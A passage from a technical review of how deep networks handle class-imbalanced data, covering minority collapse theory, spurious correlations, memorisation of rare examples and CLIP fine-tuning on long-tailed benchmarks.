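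Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that the angles between the minority weight vectors shrink as $R$ grows and reach zero at a finite threshold. Beyond that threshold the vectors also have the same length, so they coincide, which is called minority collapse. Fang and colleagues proved only that the differences between the minority vectors go to zero as $R$ goes to infinity.

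Fang and colleagues also trained real VGG and ResNet networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, and the minority weight vectors again merged once $R$ was large enough. The model accurately predicted the threshold for a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, although they set its length limits using the trained networks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Some of the ratios were extreme, however. With seven majority classes, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached full collapse at $R = 5{,}000$, which leaves one image in each minority class.

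A collapsed network gives all the minority classes the same score, so it cannot fit their training images. Minority collapse is therefore a form of underfitting and cannot explain the gap in networks that fit nearly all their rare training images, as Ye and colleagues' ResNet-32 did on CIFAR-10 at $R = 100$.

Fang and colleagues also measured test accuracy, keeping five or six training images in each minority class and comparing majority classes of the same size with majority classes 1,000 times as large. Accuracy on the minority classes was lower with the larger majority classes. On Fashion-MNIST with three minority classes, a ResNet-18 recognised only 5.5% of minority test images at $R = 1{,}000$, whereas guessing among the three merged classes would have given about 33%. The network mainly mislabelled minority images as majority classes, which suggests that the boundary between the common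 and the rare classes was in the wrong place.

### An exact threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact point at which minority collapse begins in a closely related model. They replaced the limits on length with penalties, adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_W\sum\|w_c\|^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_H\sum\|h_{c,i}\|^2$ to the average loss. With $\lambda = \sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, the minority weight vectors coincide when

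$$\lambda > \frac{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}{n}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad R > \frac{1}{K_{\text{maj}}}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_{\min}}} - K_{\min}\right)$$

With five classes of each kind, 100 images per minority class and $\lambda = 0.005$, the threshold is $R = 3$. Reducing the penalty $\lambda$ to a tenth of that value raises the threshold to $R = 39$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\sqrt{n_{\text{maj}}}/n$, every class collapses and the network learns nothing.

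Hong and Ling tested the formula with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With 500 images in each of five majority classes and 100 in each of five minority classes, the theory predicts minority collapse at $\lambda = 0.0033$, and it occurred at that value. The collapse of all classes came somewhat earlier than predicted. To match the theory's setup, they penalised the features directly and switched off ordinary weight decay, so the agreement is weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

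For CIFAR-10 with the step profile at $R = 100$, the formula gives a threshold of $\lambda \approx 0.00028$. In experiments that were not designed to cause collapse, Hong and Ling used penalties equivalent to $\lambda \approx 0.00003$, about a ninth of the threshold. Ordinary training has no exact equivalent of $\lambda$, because weight decay acts on the earlier layers' weights rather than on the features. Still, the high training accuracy of networks on the usual benchmarks indicates that they are below the threshold.

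The geometry depends on more than the ratio $R$. Hong and Ling also let the data set grow with $R$ fixed, while reducing the penalty so that $n\lambda$ stayed constant and below $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. The arrangement then approaches the even one, with a deviation that shrinks like $1/\log n$.

Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) adds this restriction and derives a collapse threshold for every class. It also finds that strong enough regularisation makes all classes collapse, so it recommends weaker regularisation.

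### The geometry when regularisation vanishes

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite extreme, in which the penalty shrinks to zero and the model fits every training image. The solution then approaches a max-margin classifier whose features are optimised along with its weights. They proved that, after rescaling, every training image has a logit of $1 - 1/K$ for its own class and $-1/K$ for each of the others. All classes therefore have the same margin, whatever their size.

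The vectors that produce these equal logits are uneven in length and angle. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived formulas for both, which give the following values for five majority and five minority classes.

| R | Angle between majority weight vectors | Angle between minority weight vectors | Majority length ÷ minority length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96° | 96° | 1.0 |
| 10 | 98° | 88° | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99° | 70° | 2.4 |
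| 1,000 | 99° | 48° | 3.0 |

The minority weight vectors gradually move closer together as $R$ grows and coincide only as $R$ goes to infinity. The majority classes have longer weight vectors, as researchers have often seen in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. In the theory, the minority classes have longer features, which make up for their shorter weight vectors and keep the training margins equal.

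Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 25,250 images in total each time. The networks came closer to the predicted geometry than to the even one, but they converged more slowly at larger imbalance ratios, and their features matched the prediction less well than their weight vectors did.

These results differ mainly in which quantity becomes extreme while the other stays fixed. Fang and colleagues fix the length limits and let $R$ grow, so the minority eventually contributes too little to the loss to be worth separating. Thrampoulidis and colleagues fix $R$ and let the penalty vanish, so there is always enough length to separate every class. Hong and Ling's formula covers both cases, since $\lambda$ can cross the threshold from either direction. Thrampoulidis and colleagues sum the training losses instead of averaging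 them, and in those units they rule out minority collapse for any penalty below 1/2. This is consistent with Hong and Ling's threshold, which in the same units is $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ and therefore at least 1.

The results on how rare classes merge assume only two class sizes, except for the ReLU paper's, which include a separate threshold for every class. Hong and Ling proved that, for any class sizes, each class shrinks to a point and equally large classes share the same angles. But most benchmarks have an exponential profile with no groups of equally large classes, so neither the simple threshold nor the angles in the table apply to them directly.

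### Forcing the even arrangement

One remedy is to restore the geometry of balanced data. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) fixes the final layer's weight vectors in the even arrangement before training and trains only the layers below. Each feature has to move towards its class's vector, and the best direction does not depend on how many images the class has. The paper proves that neural collapse can then occur even on imbalanced data, and proposes a loss that converges better than cross-entropy. Later methods rotate the fixed arrangement during training or use penalties to push a trainable final layer towards it.

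The even arrangement of $K$ classes needs at least $K-1$ feature dimensions. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048, so it cannot produce this arrangement for the 8,142 classes of iNaturalist 2018.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, proved that a trainable final layer can also reach the even arrangement if the loss gives each class equal weight:

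$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i \ell(h_{c,i},\,c)$$

Once all the images of a class share one feature, this loss has one term per class and no longer depends on class sizes, so the theorem covers any class sizes. Li and colleagues also considered classes that have a weight vector but no training images. The weight vectors of these empty classes all coincide and are at right angles to those of the other classes. The other classes' vectors are still evenly arranged among themselves. This resembles the limit of minority collapse, in which the minority classes have no images left.

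Li and colleagues weight the loss by inverse class frequency, a standard method whose effect fades in long training when the logits can grow without limit. Their theorem avoids this by fixing the length of every feature and weight vector at one. They call this weighting optimal for neural collapse, but it is not necessarily optimal for test accuracy. Similar weights raised test error in Cao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100.

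### Leaving rare classes some spread

*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* argues against forcing rare classes into the even arrangement completely. A class with five training images may need some variation among its features if new images are to land in the right place. The paper measures a class's spread $s_c$ as the average squared distance of its features from their mean, and models the margin of a new image as

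$$\gamma - a s_c + Z_{\text{test}} + Z_{\text{est}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin of a fully collapsed class, and $a$ is the margin lost for each unit of spread. $Z_{\text{test}}$ is ordinary variation between images, with variance $\sigma^2$. $Z_{\text{est}}$ is the error from learning the class from few images, with variance $\phi(s_c)/n_c$. Both are normally distributed, so with $Q$ as before, the error on new images is

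$$E_c = Q\!\left(\frac{\gamma - a s_c}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \phi(s_c)/n_c}}\right)$$

The crucial assumption is that $\phi$ falls as the spread rises from zero. More spread then lowers the margin but also makes it less variable, and the second effect matters most when $n_c$ is small. Setting the derivative at $s_c = 0$ to zero gives a threshold:

$$n^* = \frac{-\gamma\,\phi'(0) - 2a\,\phi(0)}{2a\sigma^2}$$

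Any class with fewer than $n^*$ training images has lower error with some spread than with none. If $\phi$ decreases over the whole range of possible spreads, the best spread is larger for rarer classes.

For example, if $a = 1$, $\gamma = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\phi(s) = 10e^{-2s}$, then $\phi(0) = 10$ and $\phi'(0) = -20$, so $n^* = (40 - 20)/2 = 10$.

| Training images | Error with no spread | Best spread | Error with the best spread |
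|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.7% | 0.48 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 0.22 | 12.0% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 0 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 0 | 3.4% |

With these numbers, the benefit is modest even for the rarest classes, and it depends entirely on how steeply $\phi$ falls. With $\phi(s) = 10e^{-s}$, the threshold is zero and full collapse is best for every class. The paper does not derive $\phi$ from the behaviour of trained networks. It bases its assumption about $\phi$ partly on earlier experiments, which found that tighter training clusters can go with lower test accuracy. It also assumes that $a$, $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $\phi$ are the same for all classes, and that each class has the same spread in training and test.

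The paper's training method fixes the weight vectors in the even arrangement where one exists. It also requires larger margins for rarer classes, in proportion to $n_c^{-1/4}$, as in the LDAM loss. A small extra layer switches off some feature entries for each image, so that different classes can use different entries. The next table gives the accuracies the paper lists for CIFAR-100-LT at $R = 100$. All the methods except cross-entropy used a ResNet-34.

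| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 36.9% | 11.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed even weight vectors | 74.2% | 52.9% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Weight balancing | 72.6% | 51.9% | 32.6% | 53.4% |
| Partial collapse | 74.7% | 55.8% | 31.7% | 54.7% |

Partial collapse has the best overall accuracy, but weight balancing is slightly better on the Few classes. The main results use a single random seed. In a separate experiment with three seeds, Few accuracy had a standard deviation of more than one point, so the differences of one or two points between the last three rows are not very reliable.

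The margins seem to matter more than the extra layer. Removing the layer lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 points and Few accuracy by a similar amount, while removing the margins lowered Few accuracy by 4.9 points. Using the same margin for every class gave 52.8% overall, so the benefit comes from giving rarer classes larger margins. Cao and colleagues had already found that such margins help, and their explanation did not involve spread.

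The paper also measured the spread of test features. On CIFAR-100-LT, the spread of the Few classes was 1.76 times that of the Many classes with the new loss, and 1.33 times with cross-entropy. On iNaturalist, the ratios were 1.40 and 1.01. This fits the idea that rare classes benefit from more spread, but the test spread would also be larger if the network had learned a class badly and scattered the features of its test images.

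A more direct experiment added a penalty that pulled the training features of each Few class towards their mean. Over three seeds, the strongest penalty lowered Few accuracy from 33.3% to 29.7%, while training accuracy averaged over the classes stayed at 99.6% or higher. Forcing these features closer together therefore seems to harm rare classes, though the penalty may have changed other things too. The experiment didn't test whether spreading the features out would help.

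Without the penalty, the normalised spread of the Few classes was about 0.004 on training images and 0.33 on test images. Even the network that was supposed to preserve spread had almost completely collapsed on its rare training images. The model assumes that these two spreads are equal, so the roughly 80-fold difference between them is a problem for it.

### Training geometry and test error

The free-feature models contain only labels and class sizes, not images. Shuffling a training set's labels would not change the class sizes, so the models would predict the same geometry. But a network that had memorised the shuffled labels would be useless on new images. Training geometry alone therefore cannot determine test error. Hong and Ling say they do not address generalisation and that most studies of its relation to neural collapse are empirical. They cite experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST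 and CIFAR-10 in which test features did not collapse.

Two-class problems give a clear counterexample. With two classes, the geometry that Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe is perfectly even at every imbalance ratio, yet Cao and colleagues' network made far more errors on the rare negative film reviews than on the positive ones. That network had not reached the limit that the theory describes, but Lyu and colleagues' calculations show that a large gap can remain in a two-class max-margin classifier with fixed features.

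Making the geometry more even does not reliably improve test accuracy either. In Fang and colleagues' model, repeating each minority image $R$ times restores equal angles. They tested repetition rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST with $R = 1{,}000$. With five minority classes, the best rate raised a VGG-11's minority accuracy from 20.3% to 57.2%. The best rate was never 1,000, even though that rate should make the angles equal.

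Lu and colleagues found an uneven arrangement that did better than the even one. In their analysis, scaling whole margins leads to the even arrangement as $R$ goes to infinity, with classes about 96° apart. Scaling each logit by its own class's factor instead puts the minority classes about 104° apart when they make up five of the ten classes. They attribute logit scaling's much higher accuracy on the worst class of CIFAR-10 to these wider angles. But a difference of 8° seems too small to explain a 31-point advantage, so logit scaling probably also helped in other ways, for example by moving the boundary between common and rare classes.

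The best test of whether uneven weight vectors cause the gap is to make them even and measure what remains. On CIFAR-100-LT, the network with fixed even weight vectors was still 44 points more accurate on the Many classes than on the Few, compared with 53 points for cross-entropy. This 9-point reduction is not due to geometry alone, because the method also adjusts the logits after training.

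## Do larger networks, better training or pretraining narrow the gap?

A larger network can fit rare examples more easily, but researchers disagree about whether this helps it recognise new ones. In some experiments, extra capacity raised the error on rare groups of images. In others, networks had to memorise unusual training images to recognise similar new ones.

### Larger networks and misleading cues

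Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of different sizes on data with a misleading cue. One task was to decide whether the person in a CelebA photograph was blond. Most blond people in the training set are women, so gender is a useful but unreliable cue, and blond men make up less than 1% of the images. The other task, Waterbirds, was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appeared against a matching background of water or land.

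Each combination of label and cue formed a group, and the training loss gave all four groups equal weight. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues widened a ResNet-10. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on a growing number of random combinations of pretrained features. The table gives the error on the worst group.

| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
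| CelebA, networks that fit every training image | 0% | up to more than 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average test error but did worse on the rarest group. Without the weights, the worst group's error was high at every size.

Their explanation starts from the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Suppose each example has a noisy core feature that reflects the true label, a clear cue that points to the wrong label for minority examples, and many noise features. As in Lyu and colleagues' model, the classifier can memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise to the weight vector, and every memorised example lengthens the vector.

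A classifier that relies on the cue has to memorise only the minority, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example, in any group, whose core feature is too noisy. If 300 of 3,000 examples contradict the cue and the core feature is too noisy in 30% of all examples, relying on the cue means memorising 300 examples and relying on the core feature means memorising 900. The shortest vector therefore relies on the cue. A small model can't memorise the minority, so it gets a lower reweighted loss by using the core feature.

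Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the data had both the cue and the imbalance. In simulations with 3,000 examples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the larger models had the lowest worst-group error.

Deleting majority images also reversed the effect of network size. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. This fits Mor and Carmon's calculation that undersampling helps a max-margin classifier whose margins are equal.

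Lu and colleagues dispute that overparameterisation makes networks rely on misleading cues. They multiplied each group's margins by a different factor, which raised worst-group accuracy in larger networks too. The choice of loss clearly matters, but this result is compatible with that of Sagawa and colleagues, who used reweighting. Unlike margin factors, reweighting does not change the max-margin classifier.

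### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner may have to memorise unusual examples to get close to the lowest possible error. In this theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as red sports cars seen from behind, and many of them are rare. A training set may contain only one image of a rare subpopulation, and the learner can't tell it from a mislabelled image or a useless outlier.

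Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 training images are each the only example of their kind, and that each kind makes up about 1 in 50,000 new images. Together, these kinds account for 10% of new images. A learner that memorises every isolated example will recognise some of these new images, many of which it would otherwise get wrong, but it will also memorise useless examples.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory with a formal measure of memorisation. For a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ it is

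$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

A typical image scores near 0, because the network would label it correctly even without training on it. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on random subsets of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not, because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

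About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly affected a test image of the same class. These pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image.

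They then removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images. Those images account for nearly all of the overall drop. Some pairs are artefacts of how the dataset was made. The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but over 80% of the effects were weaker.

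Another experiment showed that the memorisation occurs in the features. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and repeatedly retrained only the final layer on 70% subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen features already placed unusual images near others of their class, even when those images were left out of the final layer's training data. Models of overfitting that treat the features as fixed omit this memorisation in the features.

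### Do the two results conflict?

Memorising an example can't help with new ones in Sagawa and colleagues' model, because the classifier does it through noise that no other example shares. It does help in Feldman's model, where new examples from the same subpopulation resemble the memorised one. Sagawa and colleagues' model also includes a core feature that would work for every group, whereas Feldman's rare subpopulations have too little in common with the others for a general rule to cover them. Real images presumably include both situations.

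*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that some reliance on a misleading cue can improve ordinary test performance when the same correlation holds in the test data. This may be why Sagawa and colleagues' average error improved.

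Both sets of experiments concern rare kinds of image within a class, not rare classes. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 have classes of equal or nearly equal size, and blond men are a small part of the class of blond people. An offset to a rare class's logit can correct part of its error, but blond men have no logit of their own, and raising the logit for "blond" would also mislabel more dark-haired women. Long-tailed benchmarks also lack a deliberate misleading cue, though a class with five images may contain one by chance.

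### Network size under class imbalance

In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) trained ResNets of different sizes, up to about 60 million parameters, on balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100. Accuracy kept rising with network size on the balanced data, but on the long-tailed data it peaked at about 20 million parameters and then declined.

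Accuracy on the imbalanced data declined only slightly, staying roughly between 47% and 50%. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues describe these figures as accuracy on minority classes, but they look more like averages over all classes, because even specialised methods rarely get near 50% on the Few classes of this benchmark. They also give the imbalance ratio as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another. The experiment suggests that very large networks don't help here, but it doesn't show that they widen the gap.

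They also compared 12 networks of different designs and found almost no correlation (0.14) between accuracy on balanced and imbalanced CIFAR-100. All 12 scored within about three points of each other on the balanced data, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, a design that is slightly better on balanced data is not necessarily better on long-tailed data.

### Tuned standard training

Batch size also matters more when the classes are unequal. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that it hardly affected accuracy on balanced CIFAR-100, but that small batches worked better under severe imbalance, even though many of them contained no images from rare classes. They suggest that the extra randomness of small batches reduces overfitting.

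Data augmentation, which crops, flips or otherwise alters the training images, helped the minority classes much more than the majority. TrivialAugment, which applies one random alteration to each image, did best on balanced data, while AutoAugment, which uses combinations of alterations chosen by an earlier search, did best on imbalanced data.

Tuning these settings removed most of the advantage of specialised losses. The next table compares Cao and colleagues' 2019 results with those of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, who combined small batches with strong augmentation, label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) and averaging of the weights over time. All figures are average test accuracies at R = 100.

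| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, tuned | CIFAR-100, 2019 | CIFAR-100, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.4% | 84.9% | 38.3% | 47.7% |
| LDAM loss with deferred reweighting | 77.0% | 84.9% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Tuned cross-entropy did better than the older margin method on both benchmarks, and adding the margin method to tuned training did not help. Reweighting and resampling from the start of training lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Part of the improvement over the 2019 results comes from using a much larger network, a WideResNet-28-10 instead of a ResNet-32, so larger networks can do better on long-tailed data when the rest of the training suits them.

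These results don't make every correction for imbalance redundant. The comparison leaves out logit adjustment, which had beaten the LDAM loss in earlier work, and average accuracy doesn't measure how much of the gap between classes remains. Some of the numbers are also odd. Tuned cross-entropy scored 84.2% on CIFAR-10 at R = 50, slightly less than at R = 100, even though the training set at R = 50 was more balanced and had more images.

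The tuned networks still fitted all their training images, so the improvement must come from better generalisation. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that methods that clustered rare-class training features more tightly tended to have lower test accuracy. This agrees with the experiment in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, where squeezing the rare classes' features together reduced accuracy on those classes. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared only five methods, and the differences between them were small.

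### Flatter minima for rare classes

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $s$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(w + s\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}\right)$$

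Rangwani and colleagues argued in *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2022) that reweighted training can leave the loss on rare classes at a saddle point, where it still curves downwards in some directions. They argued that SAM with a large enough $s$ helps the network escape to a flatter minimum, which generalises better.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues proposed a version with a larger $s$ for minority classes. In a two-dimensional example, ordinary training put the boundary close to the minority's points and their version moved it away, so it may work partly as another way of adjusting the margin. In tuned networks at R = 100, it raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 47.7% to 47.1% on CIFAR-100. Combining it with a self-supervised loss (one that needs no labels) and extra label smoothing for rare classes gave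 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on CIFAR-100.

### Pretrained models on long-tailed benchmarks

Pretraining makes a much larger difference. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained ResNet-50 helped more under severe imbalance than with balanced classes, though they report relative improvements, which look larger when the starting accuracy is low. They also found that larger pretraining datasets helped more, and that self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet did better than supervised pretraining on the same images.

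Most recent work on these benchmarks uses CLIP. Because CLIP learned from captions, it can classify an image without any training on the benchmark, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image's feature with the features of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* compares zero-shot classification with three ways of training CLIP on the long-tailed data. One of these, light fine-tuning, trains only a small added module and the final layer. All three use logit adjustment and start the final layer from the text features of the class names.

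| Method | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | Places-LT: Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 45.9% |
| Final layer only | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 50.3% | 48.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 48.5% | 36.2% |
| Light fine-tuning | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 53.1% | 50.9% |

Lightly fine-tuning CLIP leaves a gap between Many and Few of 8 points on ImageNet-LT and less than 1 on Places-LT, compared with 58 and 37.5 points for plain cross-entropy without CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP has almost no gap on ImageNet-LT and does better on Few than on Many on Places-LT, as expected, since it never trained on either benchmark's unequally sized classes.

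The decision boundary needs correcting even with CLIP. The same paper tested its method on ImageNet-LT by adding one part at a time, starting with a randomly initialised final layer trained with cross-entropy on frozen CLIP features.

| Training | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only, cross-entropy | 82.6% | 56.7% | 13.8% |
| With light fine-tuning | 84.7% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| With logit adjustment as well | 79.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% |
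| With the final layer started from class names | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% |

The gap in the top row is 69 points, larger than for networks trained from scratch. The same frozen features give about 68% accuracy on the Few classes when the decision boundaries are set from class names. The features were therefore good enough, and training the final layer on imbalanced data lost most of the accuracy they could have given. The short training run may exaggerate the effect, because a randomly initialised layer has little time to learn a class with five images. Logit adjustment raised accuracy on the Few classes by 28 points, much more than it usually does for networks trained from scratch.

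### Full and light fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the Few classes of ImageNet-LT from 67.7% to 53.8%, even with logit adjustment. The paper attributes the loss to feature deviation. It measured how close each image's feature was to its class average. For rare classes, the distributions of these similarities differed between training and test images after full fine-tuning, but were close after light fine-tuning. The small training sample doesn't explain this difference between the methods, because although it could make training images look closer to their average, it would do so under both.

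How little a light fine-tuning method changes the model matters more than the method's design. Training a small random selection of CLIP's existing weights gave 72.2% accuracy on the Few classes, almost as good as the 73.4% from the best purpose-built module.

In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) repeated the comparison with corrected code. Full fine-tuning scored 71.6% overall on ImageNet-LT, compared with 73.6% for training only the final layer. They found that full fine-tuning was sensitive to the learning rate, so the size of the harm varies between experiments. In *LT-Soups*, Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) list 63.9% on the Few classes for full fine-tuning, 10 points higher than in the earlier table.

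Compared with full fine-tuning, light fine-tuning can raise accuracy on rare classes but lower it on common ones. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of CIFAR-100 with three imbalance ratios and different proportions of common and rare classes, counting any class with more than 100 images as common. On average, light fine-tuning was 6.2 points more accurate on the rare classes and 2.7 points less accurate on the common ones. Light fine-tuning did best when most classes were rare, and full fine-tuning did best when most were common, so the choice of method depends on the proportion of rare classes, not just on the imbalance ratio.

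The paper's own method fine-tunes several copies of CLIP on subsets with different degrees of imbalance, averages their weights, and retrains the final layer on all the data. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Method | CIFAR-100-LT: Many | Few | ImageNet-LT: Many | Few | iNaturalist: Many | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.1% | 69.3% | 79.8% | 63.9% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
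| Light fine-tuning | 85.2% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 71.5% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| Averaged copies | 88.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 70.7% | 76.7% | 78.2% |

Averaging recovers most of the accuracy that light fine-tuning loses on common classes, but it loses some accuracy on rare classes on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. Light fine-tuning reverses the gap on iNaturalist, where accuracy is 9 points higher on the rare ("Few") classes than on the common ("Many") ones.

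### Images unlike those in pretraining

CLIP helps much less when the benchmark's images or classes are rare on the web. Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, compared published methods and found that most pretrained models beat the best models trained from scratch by a relative 22% to 27% on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, but by at most 6% on iNaturalist. Zero-shot CLIP can often identify an organism's kingdom or phylum but is poor at identifying its species.

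Chen and Su then compared two models on medical images, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a lightly fine-tuned CLIP, using accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Images | From scratch, cross-entropy | CLIP, cross-entropy | From scratch, logit-adjusted | CLIP, logit-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 94.7% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Skin lesions | 58.1% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 13.6% | 11.1% | 24.6% | 20.8% |

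On chest X-rays, CLIP did worse than the small network with either loss. With cross-entropy, its test accuracy on the Few classes was 0%, and logit adjustment raised it to 11.3%. The two networks also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But logit adjustment helped on all three collections, while pretraining helped on only two.

### Are the benchmark's rare classes rare in the pretraining data?

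A class with five images in ImageNet-LT may have thousands in CLIP's pretraining data. ImageNet-LT leaves out most of the ImageNet images for that class, but similar photographs are still on the web. High accuracy on such a class therefore doesn't show that a CLIP-pretrained network can learn from five examples.

*Unleashing the Power of Vision-Language Models for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Visual Recognition* (2025) tested zero-shot CLIP on long-tailed versions of VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs that may each contain several labelled objects. Mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, was 97.0% for the rare classes of VOC and 63.6% for the common ones. On COCO, it was 68.5% and 35.7%. The rare classes were therefore easier for CLIP before any training on either dataset.

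Shi and colleagues did not report ImageNet-LT results for a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K because that larger collection includes the same classes. The model reached 89.1% on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 80.3% for CLIP, but several classes overlap there too, and they warn that the result may reflect leaked data.

Pretraining data is itself long-tailed. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency in the pretraining data. Increasing the number of images of a concept from 100 to 1,000 would therefore raise accuracy about as much as increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000.

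This kind of correlation could arise partly because common concepts are easier to recognise. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of frequency, because it compares the same concept when paired with different things. It tests CLIP on generated images of these pairs and measures how often the words for each pair occur together in the pretraining captions, relative to chance. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the least associated pairs than for the most associated ones. Even a familiar object can therefore be harder to recognise when it appears with something it rarely accompanies in the pretraining captions.

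Newer models show a similar pattern, although the evidence is less direct. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, which process both images and text, on equal numbers of examples of each emotion. The models recognised an emotion better when its name was more common in written language. However, word frequency is only a stand-in for how often each emotion appears in the unknown training data, and emotions with common names may also be easier to see in a face.

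Pretraining supplies images of classes that are common on the web but had most of their images removed from the benchmark, and the resulting improvement is useful in practice. The gap can remain for classes that are also rare on the web, such as many species and diseases. Researchers could test whether pretrained features help a network learn from a few examples by removing every image of the Few classes from the pretraining data and repeating the fine-tuning experiments.
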